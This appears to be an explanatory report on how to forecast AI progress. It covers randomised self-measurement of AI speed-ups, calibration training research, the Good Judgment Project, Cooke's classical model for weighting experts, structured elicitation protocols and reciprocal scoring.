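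By October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR found a roughly twofold acceleration in the company's models. The two figures measure different things, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a whole company.

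### How a team can measure its own gain

A team can create the feedback that its members lack by running a small version of METR's trial:

1. List upcoming tasks and write down how long each should take with AI and without it.
2. Flip a coin for each task to decide whether to use AI, and don't drop a task because of the result.
3. Record the active working time on each task, including fixes after review.
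4. Compare the two groups, then set the result beside the saving the team forecast.

The forecasts of no-AI time don't need to be accurate. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, warns that software teams nearly always underestimate how long their work will take, so finishing late doesn't show that a team is slow. Random assignment largely removes this problem because the optimism affects both groups equally. Suppose tasks done without AI take 1.3 times their forecast no-AI time, and tasks done with AI take 1.04 times theirs. AI then changed the time by a factor of 1.04 / 1.3 = 0.8, a saving of 20%. If the team had forecast a saving of 50%, its forecast was 30 percentage points too high.

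The number of tasks matters more than the precision of the forecasts. If a team's task times vary as much as those in METR's first trial, it would need about 160 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 24% time saving, but only about 25 to detect a halving of the time. A team that believes AI has made it three times as fast can therefore check this quickly, but a team expecting a modest gain will have to pool many people's work.

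The team also needs to decide whose time to count. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. METR counted the developer's time after review but not the reviewer's, so a team that wants to know the total time should count both.

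The hardest part of such a test is getting people to do some tasks without AI, and this difficulty spoiled METR's second trial. One alternative is to have each person use AI for everything or for nothing during the test. METR notes that this design stops people from holding back particular tasks, but that it also makes refusals to take part more likely and is worse at detecting differences.

A team that measures how AI affects its speed gets feedback on one set of tools and one kind of work. A team that measured a slowdown in March 2025 and still relied on that figure a year later would probably have underestimated how much AI could help it. Calibration training also relies on scored forecasts, but it aims to teach a skill that carries over to new questions.

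## Training forecasters in probability and calibration

In the simplest form of calibration training, people answer many questions, state how likely each answer is to be right, and see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who was right about only 65% of the answers they called 80% likely learns to say 65% when they feel that sure. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that a person can answer hundreds of questions this way in a few hours. Most AI experts have never had that much feedback on their forecasts. But the practice questions are usually trivia, because organisers can score them at once, so the method is useful only if the lesson carries over to other questions.

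### Training on general knowledge

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Participants chose between two answers and gave a probability that their choice was right. After each session, the researchers showed them a graph of their stated probabilities against the share they got right and discussed it with them for five to ten minutes. Participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with three sessions.

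About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training, so organisers may save time by testing experts first. The improvement from training carried over modestly to several related kinds of question but not to two others.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the 24 people they had trained, between three months and a year after the training. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they compared these 15 with 12 untrained people and 8 people, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

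| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus share right, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal is 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the other two. However, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this was partly luck, because the test was about as hard as the training questions. The last row supports this. Participants overall got 81% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones right, so their confidence should have differed by about 23 points, but a sensitivity of 0.30 means that it differed by only about 7. Training had lowered people's confidence to a level that suited this test, but the trained group was no better than untrained people at noticing when questions got harder.

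All eight researchers were underconfident. They knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they seem to have corrected too far. Similarly, an expert who hears that forecasters have underestimated AI might raise every forecast too much.

### Calibration and knowledge need different training

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether feedback on calibration also improves resolution. They showed slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history, and the students gave the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, had a 45-minute break or training session, and then judged 100 new slides.

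One group used the session to go over a graph of their calibration with an experimenter. Another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Half of the slides were hard, and on these the three groups changed as follows:

| Hard slides, before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
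| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve resolution. The lecture improved resolution but didn't reduce overconfidence, and on the easy slides it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11. The feedback group's Brier scores did not improve significantly more than the untrained group's. On the hard slides, only the students who had heard the lecture ended up with better Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% for every slide.

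Benson and Önkal found a similar result with football forecasts in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on resolution improved nothing, presumably because people who learn that they can't distinguish strong teams from weak ones still don't know which teams are strong.

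Calibration training could help a virologist who consistently underrates AI, but a virologist who can't tell which tasks are hard for an AI system needs to learn about AI systems.

### Courses for professionals

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and combines repeated tests and feedback with two techniques:

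- **Equivalent bet.** An analyst who has given a 90% range imagines choosing between a prize if the true value is inside it and a prize from a game with a 90% chance of winning. Preferring the game means that the range is too narrow.
- **Premortem.** The analyst assumes the estimate is wrong and thinks of plausible reasons why.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), used an idea similar to the premortem. Asking people to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one moderately reduced their overconfidence.

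Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations, giving 90% ranges for some and judging true-or-false statements for others. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. But they had started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and were more so afterward. Analysts who improved on one kind of question were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general but no better at judging what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the change may come from taking the tests twice.

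Learning to give wider ranges could help with AI, because many forecasts of benchmark scores are ranges. For example, the Manifold traders' 90% interval for FrontierMath Tier 4 did not include the result. But the 80% intervals in the AI 2025 survey were about the right width, so not every group needs to widen its ranges.

Attempts to calibrate forecasters with less training time or without an experienced trainer have had mixed results. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly improved the students' calibration and accuracy, though the researchers call the study exploratory. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*,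 tested feedback designed to work without an experienced trainer. They found no improvement in calibration in experiments with 610 and 871 people.

People who practise alone also notice that the skill doesn't fully carry over to new kinds of questions. *Takeaways from calibration training* reports that its writer was right on 75% of 63 answers given at 80% confidence and 56% of 101 given at 60%, which is close to perfect calibration. But the writer felt less well calibrated after switching to a different kind of question, and needed more practice and feedback to adjust.

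### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of professionals with good calibration. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, list them alongside expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, and note that all three groups get clear, repeated feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can collect 200 scored forecasts in a year, which is about the number of questions Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered before their first feedback.

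Weather forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day, so they don't have to apply what they learn to a new kind of forecast. AI experts who answer a few long-range questions a year don't have these advantages.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on training comes from IARPA's geopolitical forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast world events, with questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments within the tournament.

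In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to no training, "scenario training" or "probability training". It also randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, work in a team, or trade in a prediction market. The training took about 45 minutes at the start of the year. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to use past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. From the second year, the project combined the two trainings into one module, which never took more than an hour.

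The project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so halving its scores puts them on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Among people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, the results were:

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement | Improvement among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% | 10% (all were new) |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% | 10% |
| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% | 3% |
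| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% | 7% |

Scenario training led to an 11% improvement, about the same as probability training (first row). Mellers and colleagues, with a larger group of participants, found that probability training helped more.

The overall difference was statistically significant every year, which is impressive for less than an hour of training. The last column is most relevant to experts with no forecasting record. Newcomers improved every year, but none of their gains in the last three years was significant on its own, partly because the groups were small.

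A year of experience did not produce a similar gain. Untrained people who returned for a second year scored no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year untrained returners scored slightly worse, even though all of them had been able to see their Brier scores. A Brier score measures how accurate forecasts were, but it doesn't show whether they were too high, too low or too extreme.

Training improved both calibration and resolution in the tournament, whereas feedback improved only calibration in Stone and Opel's experiment. The tournament training probably improved resolution because it also covered where to look for information, such as past cases, polls and statistical models.

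Teamwork helped more than training. In the middle weeks of questions in the second year, people working alone averaged scores of 0.195 without training and 0.18 with it, while teams averaged 0.16 without training and 0.14 with it (lower is better). The project had put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, the first superforecasters, into teams of their own, and they averaged 0.095. They also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

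### What the training taught

The project first taught forecasters about reference classes and averaging, and by the third year its training also covered updating forecasts and reviewing past errors.

A forecaster taking the outside view starts from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. In September 2011 the project asked whether a lethal confrontation would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Such confrontations had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, and the project's best forecasters started from about that figure.

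Some forecasters lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed without an incident, which is one kind of updating. If an event is equally likely at any time and has a 20% chance of happening within four months, then after two months without it, the chance that it happens in the remaining two is about 11%. People often forgot this step. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a failure to update. Those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time.

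On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, with scores equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% respectively. One surprise is weak evidence about the method, but it shows that training can make people do worse when a rare event happens.

The training also taught people to average estimates from different sources, such as models, polls and expert panels. Averaging doesn't remove bias the sources share, so it is much less useful on questions where everyone underrates AI.

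In a post-mortem, forecasters review a question after learning the answer and work out where their reasoning went wrong. This is the hardest step for AI experts to use, because few of their forecasts have known answers.

In the fourth year, the project asked trained people to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used reference classes were the most accurate, even after adjusting for how hard each question was. Forecasts linked to post-mortems were much less accurate, probably because people do post-mortems after bad forecasts. People chose which principles to use, so these comparisons don't prove that any principle caused better forecasts. But they are some evidence for using reference classes, which forecasters can also do without a record of past forecasts.

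The later training also included a section on politics, covering the people in power and how institutions work. Forecasts that used its principles were not clearly better. However, people who knew more about politics made more accurate forecasts, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), so the knowledge was useful but a few slides weren't enough to teach it.

### Does the training carry over to AI?

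The experiments above tested people on trivia, art, football, city populations and world politics, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI. The superforecasters' record on AI questions is also indirect evidence, and it is mixed. They were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial with beginners but less accurate than domain experts on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

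These results reflect selection more than training. The project drew its first 60 superforecasters equally from all the groups in the experiment, so a third had received no training when they were chosen. They had done well on geopolitics partly because they knew a lot about it, an advantage they may not have had on AI.

Reference classes could explain both results. Most people who try to learn difficult skills without a teacher fail, so a forecaster who started from those cases would correctly expect few beginners to succeed in the laboratory. In 2022, no AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the obvious reference class suggested a low probability. A better one would have been how quickly AI scores had risen on other tests, but choosing it takes some knowledge of AI. The advice in scenario training to avoid predicting too much change was sensible for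 world politics but could make forecasts of AI worse.

Lower confidence would have helped the superforecasters in 2022, but not by much. Their forecasts for the four AI outcomes, all of which happened, averaged about 10%, for an average squared error of 0.82. Forecasting 20% for all four would have reduced the error to 0.64, still far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%.

### A practice set for AI experts

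AI experts can get feedback on AI questions quickly if they choose questions with answers that arrive within weeks. A virologist could do this as follows:

1. Write 40 questions with clear rules for scoring them. Some could ask whether a current model will solve a particular problem from the virologist's own work, and others whether the best published score on a named benchmark will pass a certain level within six weeks.
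2. Give each one a probability of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% before anyone runs the model.
3. Score the questions in batches of ten, and look at the results before starting the next batch.
4. Compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

An invented record might look like this:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Number that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
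| 10% | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 30% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| 70% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The virologist's forecasts averaged 40%, so the expected total was 16 events, but 22 happened. No single row is strong evidence on its own. For example, if 12 independent events each had a 10% chance, three or more would happen about 11% of the time. But the forecasts were too low in every row, and a total at least 6 away from the expected 16 would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

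A trivia course wouldn't have revealed this pattern, because it teaches people to be less sure in both directions. Moving every forecast 10 points towards 50% would have lowered the virologist's Brier score on these questions from 0.21 to 0.205, while adding 10 points to every forecast below 90% would have lowered it to 0.19. Even perfect calibration would have lowered it only to about 0.186, so any further improvement would have to come from learning which tasks AI can do.

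The 4% figure assumes that the questions are independent, but AI questions often aren't, because one strong new model can settle many of them at once. If the questions came in groups of four that always had the same answer, the standard deviation of the total would double, and a gap of 6 would be unremarkable. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they think the events are independent. This is a good reason to score the questions in batches and to include several models and kinds of task.

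Forty forecasts is also a small sample, so the virologist should raise the next forecasts by perhaps half of the 15-point gap and then check again, to avoid overcorrecting like the eight researchers in 1980. Each new generation of models needs a new table, because an expert who underrated the last generation may overrate the next.

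## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Organisers can use practice questions like the virologist's to decide how much weight to give each expert's forecast. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Those who describe their uncertainty best on the test questions get the most weight on the others. Governments and health agencies have used the method for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

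### How the classical model works

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every test question. For example, an expert who is asked what percentage of new problems a model will solve might answer 40, 50 and 60. These numbers divide the scale into four bins: below 40, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, and above 60. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers will fall into the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

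The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit the expected ones. The analyst first calculates a statistic:

statistic = 2 × N × (sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p))

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and p is the expected share. The sum in brackets, called the relative information, is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to it. If a calibrated expert answers many unrelated questions, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, of a statistic at least as large as the expert's. A high score means chance could easily explain the mismatch.

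Suppose two experts, Eva and Femi, each answer ten test questions.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Eva | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| Femi | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Eva's 90% ranges, when only about one in ten should have. One fell outside Femi's, which is what we should expect.

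Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that nobody can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because ten answers can't split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. They also compare two experts whose answers were identical, except that one gave four medians that were exactly right. The model puts an exact hit in the bin below the median, so this expert's counts were 1, 6, 2 and 1. That gave a score of 0.39, while the other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

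An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones:

information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the scale that the bin covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer of 40, 50 and 60 gives bins covering 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of the scale, for an information score of 1.15. An answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The analyst averages these scores over all the test questions.

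Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If Eva's average information score is 1.15 and Femi's is 0.55, their products are 0.016 and 0.37, so Eva gets 4% of the weight and Femi gets 96%. Eva's ranges are half as wide as Femi's, but this hardly helps her, because calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do.

With only ten questions, the weights can depend heavily on one or two answers. If two of the five true values that fell outside Eva's ranges had landed just inside them, her counts would have been 2, 4, 3 and 1, her calibration score 0.31 and her weight 49%.

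Finally, analysts usually set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. They try each expert's score as the cut-off, combine the remaining experts' forecasts, and score the combined forecast on the test questions as if it came from another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the best result. In this example, any cut-off between 0.014 and 0.68 gives Femi all the weight.

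The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Many people average the quantiles instead, which can give very inaccurate forecasts. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

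### Weights don't correct a bias that everyone shares

The classical model chooses among experts but doesn't adjust their forecasts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to assume that analysts are correcting the experts as they would an instrument.

The calibration score also ignores the direction of an error. An expert who usually underrates AI might have counts of 0, 1, 4 and 5, and one who usually overrates it might have 5, 4, 1 and 0. Both score about 0.0003. If the whole panel underrates AI, the model gives most of the weight to whoever underrates it least, and the combined forecast is still too low. The bin counts show the direction, so organisers should add them up across experts before calculating weights. If most of the true answers lie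 above most of the medians, the panel has a shared bias, and the organisers could consider raising the forecasts.

When all the experts do badly, the model can also give nearly all the weight to one of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed a study of political violence in which 15 experts answered all 21 test questions. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the model gave one of them 98% of the weight. Hanea and Nane say that equal weights seem much better in such cases than tuning the score to spread the weight more evenly.

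### Do the weights beat equal weights?

Individual experts usually do poorly on test questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of experts in studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate. Combined forecasts do much better. Hanea and Nane examined 222 combined forecasts, a third of which weighted experts equally, and only 6.7% of the 222 scored below 0.05.

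Colson and Cooke found that weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 32 of 33 studies on the test questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test, because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions. They therefore set the weights on 80% of the test questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted forecast had the higher average product of calibration and information scores in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about once in 1,000 times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and the weighted forecast did better in 42.

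The weighted forecasts did better overall than equally weighted ones because they were narrower. They were less well calibrated, with an average calibration score on held-out questions of 0.43 across the 49 studies, against 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 earlier studies, their information score was about twice as high, roughly equivalent to a 90% range half as wide. Whether the narrower range is worth the worse calibration depends on the forecast's purpose. Someone preparing for the worst case might prefer the wider, better-calibrated range from equal weights.

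Here the same formula is used to set the weights and to evaluate them, so a simpler measure is also useful: the distance from the combined median to the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. The error with equal weights was therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights, and most of the gain came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Even the 13% may overstate the benefit of performance weights, because they were set on the same questions.

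Other researchers have found weaker results. Robert Clemen was the first to ask how the weights do on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, reset the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. The weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for the weights, but found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

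Colson and Cooke argue that testing expert weights by removing one question at a time is biased against the weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads as often as tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good, and the reweighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. The objection is sound, but the example also shows how easily noise can change the weights. Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote both favourable reviews, so independent tests would be valuable.

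Calleo's simulations, one such test, suggest that weighting works better without a cut-off. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 test questions and scored the combined forecasts on 40 new questions, using the penalty for quantile forecasts described earlier. Weights without a cut-off had penalties 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. Weights with an optimised cut-off had penalties between 6% lower and 1% higher than equal weights, because they gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

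Weights can help only if experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, which would make little difference if good scores were just luck. In the real panels, the best experts scored much higher and scores differed much more between experts than in the shuffled ones. The benefit of weighting depended mainly on the best expert. The weighted forecast's score on held-out questions was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise.

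Similarly, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that when the experts are language models, equal averaging is competitive if every model is strong but becomes fragile when unreliable models join the pool. Weights therefore help least when all the models on a panel make the same mistake.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Other protocols improve the forecasts by structuring how experts exchange information. They have to deal with anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they think of or hear, and with the risk that a confident or senior person will dominate the discussion.

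| Protocol | First estimates | Exchange | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Private | Usually anonymous, in rounds, often without a meeting | Experts revise and move towards agreement |
| IDEA | Private | Experts compare anonymous estimates and discuss their reasons | Experts revise privately, and the organisers average the results |
| SHELF | Private | Facilitated meeting at which experts see one another's distributions | The group agrees on one distribution |

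The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. It limits dominance by hiding who said what, so participants can't tell a famous professor's forecast from anyone else's. It does less to reduce anchoring, because participants can anchor on the group's earlier answers in later rounds.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first research the question and answer it alone, so other people's numbers don't influence their first estimate. In the usual question format, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best estimate, then how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Giving the extremes first makes them less likely to anchor the range on their best estimate. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private. They don't have to agree, so a dominant speaker can't prevail just by outlasting the others.

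SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies more on a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe its steps in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Experts train on a practice problem, declare their interests and evidence, and privately give a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles, in an order meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's numbers and shows all the distributions to the group. Experts often can't agree, so the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This makes it easier for experts to change their position without conceding defeat, but a persuasive speaker can still shape the answer.

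Williams, Wilson and Wilson compared SHELF, the classical model and equal weights in an elicitation for a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. But this was only one panel. SHELF was also the only method of the three that let the experts discuss the questions, so its advantage may come more from discussion than from its particular steps.

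In an ecology case study, researchers added the classical model's weights to the IDEA protocol. The weights improved some of the pooled judgments, but the researchers found no guarantee that they would in general. IDEA and the classical model are compatible, since IDEA already ends with a mathematical average and organisers can include test questions among the others.

The Good Judgment Project is better evidence that discussion helps forecasters, because its teams beat people working alone. However, agreement after a discussion isn't evidence of accuracy. The forecasters in the laboratory trial ended up within a very narrow range after seeing the result and one another's numbers. Discussion can correct a shared bias about AI only if someone in the group has the missing information, such as a recent benchmark score, and the others listen. Organisers can make this more likely by giving everyone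 the latest scores before the first private estimate.

### Finding test questions about AI

Hanea and Nane sort test questions by subject and by timing. The best ones are in the same field as the real questions and have answers that aren't known yet but soon will be. Questions about known but unpublished facts in the field, or future facts in a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes. Known facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

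For AI, organisers have several sources of good questions:

- **Unreleased benchmark results.** Groups that evaluate models often have scores they haven't published yet and could collect forecasts of them first.
- **New problems.** Organisers can write or buy problems, ask experts what share a current model will solve, and then run the model. This takes days and works in almost any field.
- **Trials in progress.** Researchers can collect forecasts before they analyse their data, as happened with the laboratory trial.
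- **Upcoming releases.** When a company is about to release a model, experts can forecast its scores on benchmarks that evaluators routinely run.

The test questions should have the same format as the real ones, because skill with one format may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. The classical model is mainly for numerical quantities, and a version for yes-or-no questions would need many more test questions. The method is therefore better suited to "What will the best score be in December 2027?" than to "Will any model reach 90%?"

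Organisers also need to check which experts could already know the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, for example, includes technical staff at AI companies, some of whom may have seen a model's results before its release. If they score well on a question about those results, this may be due to access to information rather than good judgment. Questions about a model's scores from last year have a similar problem, because they mostly test memory.

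### How many test questions are enough

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions. Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 when there are up to 35 real questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe were far more sceptical. According to Williams, Wilson and Wilson, Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation ignored the extensive public data on how experts have performed. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) mention that forecasting tournaments need 100 or more questions to produce reliable scores.

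The disagreement is partly about what the scores are for. Ten questions can separate a hopeless expert from a decent one, and panels often contain both. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. But ten questions are too few to rank several decent experts, and moderate biases are hard to detect even with more questions. In Calleo's simulations with 30 unrelated test questions, an expert whose forecasts were off by half a standard deviation got a calibration score below 0.05 only 54% of the time. An expert whose ranges were 65% of the correct width did so 65% of the time.

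Related questions make this worse. If one event moves many answers in the same direction, a calibrated expert can miss all of them at once and look incompetent. The usual calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, it gave up to 68% of calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only about 5% should have scored that low. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although these figures change considerably with the assumptions.

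Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, then by Calleo's formula no number of questions can be worth more than about 15 unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 7. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so organisers may learn little more from twenty questions about one model's scores than whether each expert expected that model to be good. A better set would mix several models, trials with human users, and quantities that depend little on the latest release, such as how long people take to do a task without AI.

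### How quickly test questions go stale

Test questions about AI can go out of date, and so can the weights based on them. Experts can look up an answer once it becomes public, so a new benchmark result may be usable for only a few weeks. The weights can become misleading because an expert who understood last year's models may misjudge this year's. Someone who extended the long-run trend in METR's time horizons would have done well in 2025 but forecast too little progress in 2026, so weights from 2025 would have favoured the wrong experts in 2026.

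The cross-validation studies can't show how long weights stay useful, because the held-out questions came from the same session as the rest. But there is some evidence that general forecasting skill lasts. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and described skill as a stable trait. They also found that intelligence, measured before the forecasting began, consistently predicted accuracy. An expert's habit of giving sensible ranges may therefore last longer than their knowledge of what models can do.

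For a panel of AI experts without track records, a sensible plan is to ask 15 to 20 varied test questions in each round of forecasts and calculate new weights at least once per generation of models. Organisers should skip the cut-off for low scores, so that a few unlucky answers don't exclude anyone. They should weight experts equally unless performance weights do better on held-out questions, an option that Colson and Cooke also raise.

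### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions won't be answered for decades, and others, such as which of two policies would reduce a risk more, may never be answered. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for these cases. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. The organisers can then score a 25-year forecast within days.

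The scoring gives forecasters a reason to be careful. If they know the other team is also skilled and working hard on the question, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the true one. This argument fails if the teams collude, or if everyone settles on an obvious number to save effort, so the organisers have to make both impractical.

Reciprocal scoring measures skill at predicting other forecasters. Karger and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and say people should trust it if it reduces noise or bias, or predicts results that organisers can check. They also suggest asking for an ordinary forecast alongside each prediction of the other team. They report that the two kinds of score are highly correlated, at least over short periods.

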